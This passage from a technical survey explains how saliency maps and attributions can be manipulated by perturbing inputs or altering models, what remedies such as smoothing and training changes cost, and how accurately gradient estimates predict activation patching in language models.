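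$$\|h(x')-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the explanation and $f$ the network's output. They could make the map for a dog match the map for a cat, or spell out "this explanation was manipulated". The attack worked on six explanation methods, with 100 photographs for each, and never changed the predicted class.

Later attacks need less access to the model. In *eXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) changed explanations in a single step using only a model's predictions and explanations. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports targeted attacks on the explanation maps of CLIP.

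### Why the gradient can turn so quickly

The function $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$, which a network can compute as $x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, reproduces the effect. At $(1,\,0.999)$ the output is 1 and the gradient is $(1,0)$. A step of length 0.0014 to $(0.999,\,1)$ leaves the output at 1 but changes the gradient to $(0,1)$, which moves the whole explanation from $x_1$ to $x_2$.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe this geometrically. The inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way without changing the output. For the gradient rescaled to length 1, they proved that

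$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\;d(p,p_0)$$

Here $d(p,p_0)$ is the distance between two inputs measured along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's largest curvature nearby. In the example, the surface where the output equals 1 has a corner at $(1,1)$, so its curvature there is infinite and the bound allows any change.

Attacks on explanations and attacks on predictions therefore exploit different properties of a network. An attack on predictions works even on a purely linear classifier, but no change to the input can alter that classifier's saliency map. Attacks on explanations succeed only where the gradient changes, and they show that a network's linearisation at one image can differ greatly from its linearisation at a nearby image.

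Ghorbani and colleagues argue that explanations, like predictions, become more fragile as the number of input values grows, because many tiny changes add up. Their example is a single neuron, $g(w^\top x)$, but its gradient always points along $w$. The attack can change only the gradient's length, and their measurements rescale every map to remove differences in length. A map changes visibly only when a network has several neurons that respond to different patterns and the perturbation changes which of them are active.

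### Rounding off the corners

Dombrowski and colleagues' remedy is to replace each ReLU with a smooth curve when computing the explanation:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at $z=0$. The slope of the softplus is $1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, which rises gradually over a range of width about $1/\beta$. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the curvature is then at most $\beta C$, where $C$ depends on the weights, so a smaller $\beta$ gives a steadier explanation. (Attackers use the same substitution. A ReLU's second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so they search for the perturbation on a softplus version of the network and then apply it to the original.)

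With $\beta=1$, the gradients at $(1,\,0.999)$ and $(0.999,\,1)$ are both almost exactly $(0.5,\,0.5)$. The explanation now barely changes between these points, and it shows that both inputs matter in this neighbourhood. In the experiments on photographs, smoothing largely recovered the original maps from manipulated images. Explanations also remained harder to manipulate when the attacker knew about the smoothing.

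SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gave similar protection. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a single neuron, the softplus gradient equals the average of ReLU gradients when the noise follows a particular bell-shaped distribution. Softplus needs one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

### Altering the model instead

A developer who wants to hide something can change the model instead of the inputs. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers with an extra loss term that rewarded misleading saliency maps. In one version, they trained the model so that Grad-CAM would highlight the edge of the picture regardless of its content. For ResNet-50, this succeeded by their criterion on 97.3% of 10,000 validation photographs, while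 the model's accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 74.2%.

Heo and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned network had really started to rely on different pixels. They took a network they had trained to hide its most important pixels and removed pixels in the order given by different maps. The original network's map was about as good a guide to the altered network as to the original. The altered network's own map was a worse guide than a random order.

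In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved that such manipulation is possible in general when the data manifold has far fewer dimensions than the input space. For any classifier and any target map, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs on the manifold but has gradients close to the target. The data determine the gradient only in directions along the manifold, so someone can choose its other components freely.

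In their loan example, a bank scores applicants with weights of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income, so the gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It also adds $1000\,(0.4\times\text{income}-\text{taxes})$ to every score. No decision changes, because this term is zero for every real applicant, but the gradient becomes $(0.9,\,400.1,\,-1000)$ and gender looks negligible.

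Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that runs along the manifold. For both versions of the bank's classifier, this gives about $(0.90,\,0.09,\,0.03)$, and the discrimination is visible again. The fix is easy here because we know the tax rule exactly, but for photographs we would first have to estimate the manifold.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, added the same function to every logit of VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. The function was a multiple of the activity in the top left corner of the network's last pooling layer. Grad-CAM then highlighted the top left corner whether the picture showed a football or a dog, although every confidence stayed the same. Maps computed from the confidences instead of the logits did not change. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) also identifies reliance on a single logit as a weakness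 of maps like Grad-CAM's.

Methods that avoid gradients have their own weakness. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, attacked LIME and SHAP, a related method that divides a prediction among the input features using rules from game theory. Both methods query the model on altered copies of a record, and these copies often look unlike real records. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell the difference and built the classifier

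$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x)&\text{if }x\text{ looks like a real record}\\ \psi(x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $f$ decides purely by race or gender and $\psi$ uses a harmless decoy feature. They tested it on criminal-justice records (COMPAS), data on crime in US communities, and German credit applications.

| Dataset | LIME: top attribution moved to the decoy | SHAP: top attribution moved off race or gender | SHAP attack: decisions that still matched $f$ |
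|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

In the attack on LIME, the disguised classifier made the same decision as the biased one on every held-out record. The attack on SHAP changed up to a quarter of the decisions. It was also less effective with two decoys, when it displaced race as the top-ranked feature for only 67% of COMPAS records.

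### What an auditor can conclude

Ghorbani and colleagues don't think their attacks make explanations meaningless. A saliency map correctly measures sensitivity to infinitesimal changes at one input, both before and after the perturbation. In their words, the map is "doing what it is supposed to do", and the network's own sensitivity changes quickly between the two inputs. Both gradients of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ are exactly right. It would be a mistake to read $(1,0)$ as describing the whole neighbourhood, where a slight change could make $x_2$ decisive.

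This is a good answer to step 4 as stated, because an attacker can steer a map only if the gradient depends on the network's actual shape at each input. But it doesn't help an auditor much. The gradient $(0.9,\,400.1,\,-1000)$ correctly describes how the bank's score would respond if an applicant's taxes changed while the income stayed the same, but no applicant can make that change, and the auditor wanted to know whether the bank discriminates.

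Looking at a wider region doesn't solve this by itself. In Slack and colleagues' experiments, LIME gave a reasonable summary of how the classifier treated altered records, but the classifier treated real people's records differently. An auditor therefore has to decide which changes to the input matter and make sure the explanation method tests them. Sometimes a simpler check is enough. The disguised COMPAS classifier still labelled defendants by race, so a table of its decisions by race would have exposed it. Such a table would be less conclusive for a model that used race alongside other features correlated with it.

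Auditors can often choose their own test inputs, so perturbed images are a smaller worry for them than a model that the developer has altered. A doctor reading the explanation map for a single scan has less protection against perturbed images, and ordinary noise in the scan could change the map's details even without an attack.

It is still useful to check whether a map stays much the same when the image changes slightly, because instability is a reason not to generalise from the map. Passing the check proves little, however, as Lerma and Lucas's unvarying corner maps show.

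### The price of steadier maps

Smoothing replaces the network with a different function, which can be wrong about how the network responds to small changes in its input. At $(1,0)$, the output of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ doesn't respond to the second input unless that input rises by more than 1. But the softplus version with $\beta=1$ has the gradient $(0.73,\,0.27)$, which gives the second input over a quarter of the credit.

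Whether this counts as a loss of faithfulness depends on the size of the changes that the explanation should predict. A standard measure called infidelity, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes, makes this explicit. For an attribution $\phi$ and random changes $\delta$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\delta^\top\phi-(f(x)-f(x-\delta))\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose each input at $(1,\,0.999)$ independently goes up or down by 0.1. The infidelity is about 0.01 for the raw gradient $(1,0)$ and 0.005 for the smoothed gradient $(0.5,\,0.5)$, so the smoothed explanation is more accurate as well as steadier. If the changes are only 0.0001, only the raw gradient has zero infidelity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that stability and fidelity are "not strictly opposed". The example supports this, provided that the smoothing suits the size of the input changes being explained.

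In work on image networks, *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) ranked SmoothGrad second for robustness among the methods it compared, but last for fidelity. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the graininess of a ReLU network's gradient reflects its real reliance on fine detail. Smoothing the gradient map afterwards hides this reliance, creating what they call an "explanation gap". They measure the gap by comparing how much fine detail the original and smoothed maps contain, so they would miss a smoothed map that had the right amount of detail in the wrong place.

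Their alternative is to train the network with a smoothed ReLU from the start, so that its gradient is less grainy and needs no processing. A follow-up, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026), compared this with other remedies. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Sensitivity measures how far an attack can turn the gradient, on a scale from 0 to about 2.

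| Remedy | Accuracy | Sensitivity of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0.61 |
| Smooth activations, substituted after training | 10% | 0.00 |
| Smooth activations, used during training | 75% | 0.10 |
| Penalty on the gradient's length | 84% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |

The second row shows a risk of smoothing a network after training. The map became perfectly steady, but the smoothed network's accuracy fell to chance level for ten classes. Dombrowski and colleagues use the smoothed network only for the explanation, so users would still get the original network's predictions. With smoothing this strong, however, the explanation would describe a network that can't do the task. Milder smoothing should cause less distortion.

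The remedies that act during training avoid this mismatch, because the map comes from the same network that makes the predictions. The gradient penalty made training about four times slower, whereas a higher learning rate added almost no training time. The comparison did not measure faithfulness, so we can't conclude from it whether the steadier gradients were also better explanations. The benefits often did not carry over to maps based on a transformer's attention weights. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trained vision transformers to give more consistent maps, and a stability score for one of them rose from 0.14 to 0.27 with a small loss of accuracy.

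*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* did measure faithfulness, with a pixel-removal test. It combined adversarial training with a layer that blurs the network's internal activations. On CIFAR-10, the score for integrated gradients rose from 0.42 with standard training to 0.49, but on Fashion-MNIST it fell from 0.32 to 0.28. Accuracy fell more, from 96.3% to 66.6% on Imagenette. Adversarial training alone also made explanations change more relative to changes in the logits, and adding the blur only partly reversed this.

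In the same study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated saliency maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. On a five-point scale of agreement that they trusted the model's classification, they gave the standard networks an average of 2.02 and the adversarially trained networks with blurring an average of 3.14. The networks they trusted more were about ten percentage points less accurate on both datasets.

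## Linear approximations inside language models

A slightly altered image is still an image, but text can't change gradually. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has about 50,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. The gradient with respect to an embedding measures how the output would respond if those numbers changed slightly, but a slightly changed embedding, such as one moved 1% of the way from "Paris" to "Rome", doesn't correspond to any token.

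People usually want to know what would happen if they removed or replaced a word, which is a large change. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, point out that a gradient can be almost zero even when a large change would have a big effect. One of their examples is the softplus, the smoothed ReLU $\log(1+e^z)$. At $z=-5$ its slope is 0.0067, so the linear approximation predicts that raising $z$ by 10 will raise the output by 0.067, but the output rises by 5. The success of tiny adversarial perturbations therefore doesn't show that gradients can predict the effect of changing a word.

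Removing a word, like deleting pixels, raises the problem of what to put in the gap. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that common substitutes, such as zeros or random tokens, can be unlike any input the model was trained on.

### Patching activations

Researchers can avoid inventing a substitute by taking one from a second prompt. Suppose the first prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The second prompt swaps the names. In activation patching, researchers run the model on one prompt but replace the output of a single component with the output it gave on the other. The component might be a neuron or an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text. The rest of the network then runs as usual. If $a$ is the component's original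 activation, $a+\delta$ is its replacement and $M$ is a score such as the log-probability of "Mary", the component's effect is

$$\Delta=M(a+\delta)-M(a)$$

Each component needs its own run. GPT-2 Small has only 144 attention heads, but Gemma-2-9B, a larger model from Google, has about 600,000 neurons. Neel Nanda therefore proposed attribution patching, which replaces the measurement with a linear estimate:

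$$\hat\Delta=\nabla_a M(a)^\top\delta$$

One backward pass gives the estimates for every component. If $M$ were the softplus and the two prompts gave a neuron the values $-5$ and 5, attribution patching would give an effect of 0.067 and activation patching would give 5.

This comparison can test whether a gradient is faithful even when people can't interpret it. A head's activation is a list of numbers that means nothing to a human reader, so nobody can judge its gradient by how it looks, but researchers can patch the head and check the prediction. This is also a harder test of the gradient than an adversarial attack, because the second prompt sets the direction of the change instead of the gradient.

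Activation patching measures the effect of a chosen intervention exactly, but that effect doesn't fully show what the model relies on. The patched run mixes activations from two prompts, and the model might never produce that combination by itself. Like removing features one at a time, patching can also miss heads that duplicate each other.

### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error of the linear estimate into two parts:

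$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta+\Phi(\delta)$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the activation, so the first part measures curvature along the direction of the patch. The remainder satisfies $|\Phi(\delta)|\le L_3\|\delta\|^3/6$, where $L_3$ is an upper bound on how fast $H$ changes between the two activations. When $L_3$ was estimated from three points along the path, the bound held for 82% of the cases checked in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

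They argue that the curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network, not from the patched component. For a neuron with input $z$ and activation function $f$, the neuron's curvature alone gives an error estimate of $\tfrac12f''(z)\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the change in $z$. But the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r=0.04$). Correcting the estimates with the local formula produced errors above 750%, which were larger than the errors without any correction.

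This comparison is less decisive than it looks. Write the score as $g(f(z))$, where $g$ stands for everything after the neuron. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2}=g'(f(z))\,f''(z)+g''(f(z))\,f'(z)^2$$

The local formula leaves out the second term, which is the downstream curvature, and the factor $g'$, which measures how strongly the score depends on the neuron. Without $g'$, the correction can have the wrong size or sign, so its failure doesn't show that $f''$ is unimportant.

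Other results from Zhang and Wang suggest that the neuron's own curvature is a large source of error. In Pythia-410M, a small research model, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2% when they patched the inputs to neurons' activation functions and 4.3% when they patched the outputs. Only the activation function lies between the two, so most of the error for a typical neuron seems to arise there. In a larger Pythia model, the medians were 35.4% and 6.2%. The downstream explanation fits attention heads better, because patching replaces a head's output and the remaining non-linear steps all come later.

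### Correcting the estimate

Zhang and Wang's correction adds the missing curvature term, giving $\hat\Delta+\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. Differentiating $\nabla_aM^\top\delta$ gives the product $H\delta$ without computing the whole matrix $H$, and the calculation takes about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

For large changes, they divide the path between the activations into $K$ equal steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at the start of each:

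$$\hat\Delta_K=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla_aM(a_k)^\top\frac{\delta}{K}+\frac{\delta^\top H(a_k)\,\delta}{2K^2}\right],\qquad a_k=a+\frac{k}{K}\delta$$

The error bound shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. In the softplus example, a single correction raises the estimate only from 0.067 to 0.40, because the curvature at $-5$ is also close to zero. Five steps give 4.99, almost exactly the true effect.

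They tested the method on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. One task was choosing the right name, as in the example above. Another was completing a fact, and a third was continuing a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The table gives the average error, as a share of the range of true effects, for the five heads with the largest true effects.

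| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2 Small, years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

Across all heads, the linear estimate did much better. Its median relative error was 4.1% to 7.4% in four models, and the one-step correction reduced this to between 0.5% and 1.3%. The gradient therefore gives a good estimate of a typical head's effect but can be badly wrong for the heads with the largest effects. For example, one GPT-2 head that detects repeated words had a true effect of 0.765 on the name task, the seventh largest of the 144. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The one-step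 correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

Curvature doesn't seem to explain the large errors that remain on the factual tasks. Averaging a head's gradient over the whole path, as integrated gradients does, should recover the head's exact effect if the steps are small enough. With ten steps, the error on the Gemma-2-2B task was still 40.6%, almost the same as with the five-step correction. On the Pythia name task, increasing the number of steps from ten to 35 didn't reduce the error, which went from 17.3% to 18.5%. Much of the remaining error may come from something else, such as a mismatch between what the gradient calculation and the patching run measure.

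To identify estimates that people shouldn't trust, Zhang and Wang compare the correction with the original estimate:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

Curvature hardly affects the estimate when this reliability score is small, but could cancel or double it when the score is near 1. The repeated-word head scored 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3. In a test on Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 40% of components. These included 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

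The score requires the same calculation as the one-step correction, so anyone who has the score can apply that correction without extra computation. The score is more useful for deciding which components need a multi-step correction or a real patch. In the softplus example, the score is about 5, which correctly indicates a problem even though the one-step correction hardly helps.

Inaccurate estimates can still produce a good ranking. On the name task in GPT-2, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects, and the one-step correction found all 20. On the task with years, the five-step correction increased the overlap among the top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%. Zhang and Wang also tested about 2,500 features in each of two GPT-2 layers, using sparse autoencoders to separate features that overlap. The uncorrected estimates for these features had a correlation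 of at least 0.9996 with the true effects.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Attribution patching makes systematic errors. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that many components' errors on a single prompt have the same sign, and that a component's error often recurs on other prompts for the same task. In one example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

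They use this pattern to correct estimates they have not checked. They patch a small, varied sample of components and add the median error to the estimates for the unpatched ones. They then use the remaining compute to patch the components with the largest estimates. Suppose five linear estimates are too low by 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.30. Adding the median, 0.03, brings the first four within 0.01 of their correct values, and patching the fifth removes the one large error.

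With 256 patches per layer, this reduced the total error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B to about 1% of the total effect. The error was 17% to 26% lower than from patching only the largest estimates for the same computing time. In Qwen3-32B, a larger model, it was 14% to 18% lower, although they patched only about 1% of the neurons in each layer they tested.

A correction learned on some prompts can also improve estimates on new ones. On factual completion, it reduced the error in estimates of attention heads' average effects by 75% to 79% without any patches on the new prompts. But on the name task, it increased the error by 52% in one of the two models tested. Averaging over many prompts won't remove a consistent bias, so researchers who rely on average gradient estimates need to check at least some of them with real patches.

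### Copying weights instead of activations

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, tested a linear estimate of a different intervention. They copied one component's weights into a base model from a version of that model further trained to follow instructions. They then measured how far this restored an internal direction associated with obeying an instruction, such as writing in capital letters.

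If $F$ measures alignment with that direction and $\Delta\theta_p$ is the difference between the two models in weight $p$, the linear estimate for a component $c$ is

$$\sum_{p\in c}\Delta\theta_p\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta_p}$$

The table compares the components that the exact and linear methods ranked highest, averaged over six kinds of instruction.

| Model | Top 20 heads in common | Top 1,000 neurons in common | Time for exact neuron scores | Time for linear estimates |
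|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.0% | 80.1% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 53.3% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66.0% | 49.0% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

Two random selections of 1,000 neurons would have less than 1% in common, so the gradient clearly carries information about the effect of the weights. But in the largest model, selecting neurons by gradient alone would miss about half of the top 1,000. Some of these misses may be harmless, since neurons just either side of the cut-off could have almost equal effects. The overlap for neurons was lower in the larger models, but the three models come from different generations of Llama, so size may not be the reason.

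### Which words mattered?

Many users would rather know which words led to an answer than which heads or neurons did. Pramanik and colleagues' HETA combines three quantities for each earlier token $i$:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i=M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma I_i)$$

Here $M_i$ measures how much information flows from the token to the predicted position through the attention heads, $S_i$ measures the curvature with respect to the token's embedding, and $I_i$ is the change in the model's prediction after masking the token. $S_i$ and $I_i$ have equal weight.

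In one test, Pramanik and colleagues joined part of a story to a science passage and asked a question that only the science passage answered. The score is the attribution given to the science passage minus the attribution given to the story. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on four models, while integrated gradients scored between −0.41 and −0.28. These figures are hard to interpret because Pramanik and colleagues report scaling the attributions to add up to 1, which should keep every score between −1 and 1. As with the retraining tests on images, an explanation can also score well by marking evidence that the model didn't use.

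HETA also led on two tests of faithfulness, Soft-NC and Soft-NS. Soft-NC removes each token with a probability equal to its attribution, and a method scores higher if the prediction changes a lot. Soft-NS keeps each token with that probability, and a method scores higher if the prediction changes little. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that these tests can favour methods with high average attributions. For example, a method that gave every token an attribution of 0.9 could do well on both tests without identifying any important words, because Soft-NC would remove most of the text and Soft-NS would keep most of it.

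They fix this by raising each method's scores to a power that gives every method the same average. Pramanik and colleagues used the original tests, so higher average scores could explain some of HETA's lead. They also found that leaving out any of the three parts made HETA worse. But one of those parts is the measured effect of masking a word, so HETA's success does not show that adding curvature to a gradient is enough.

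### Training a model to be explainable

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, argue that explanations of ordinary models are unreliable because nobody trained the models to support them. They propose two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first, agreement, is that it must predict the results of a chosen set of interventions. If $\Delta\ell_y$ is the measured change in the logit for token $y$ and $\hat\Delta\ell_y$ is the predicted change, then

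$$|\Delta\ell_y-\hat\Delta\ell_y|\le\xi$$

for some tolerance $\xi$. The second, validity, is that training must have prepared the model for those interventions. They argue that gradients fail the agreement condition when people use them to predict the effect of removing a word, and that methods that insert zeros or random tokens fail the validity condition.

Their own model, Steerling-8B, learns to fill in words that a special mask token has replaced, so masking a word gives it a familiar kind of input. A word's attribution is the change in the logit when the mask replaces it, with no linear approximation. By definition, attributions match the effect of masking one word at a time, but they can still fail to match the effect of masking two words together if either one is enough to produce the answer.

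Steerling-8B also splits the hidden state just before its output layer into three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat k$, is a weighted sum of directions for more than 33,000 named concepts, $\hat u$ is a similar sum for unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear, each concept contributes separately to each logit. If a concept would add 2.5 to a logit at a strength of 1, it adds 2.0 at a strength of 0.8. Halving that strength while holding everything else fixed lowers the logit by exactly 1.0, so the linear prediction is correct for changes of any size.

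The exactness alone proves little, since anyone can split a hidden state into chosen directions and a remainder. Madsen and colleagues recognise that the model could rely mostly on the remainder, so they randomly suppress it during training and add loss terms that encourage the model to use the concepts. The linear relationship also covers only the last step of the computation, and doesn't explain how earlier layers set each concept's strength.

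Even an exact attribution can have a misleading name. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The model's response to changing this concept would match the prediction, but a reader would misunderstand what had changed. In a blind test, people rated how well names fitted the words most characteristic of each concept. The automatically generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names other people wrote. This suggests the names are recognisable, but it doesn't test whether the model's internal variables contain only what the names describe.

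Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But as with adversarial training, the explanations apply only to the newly trained network.
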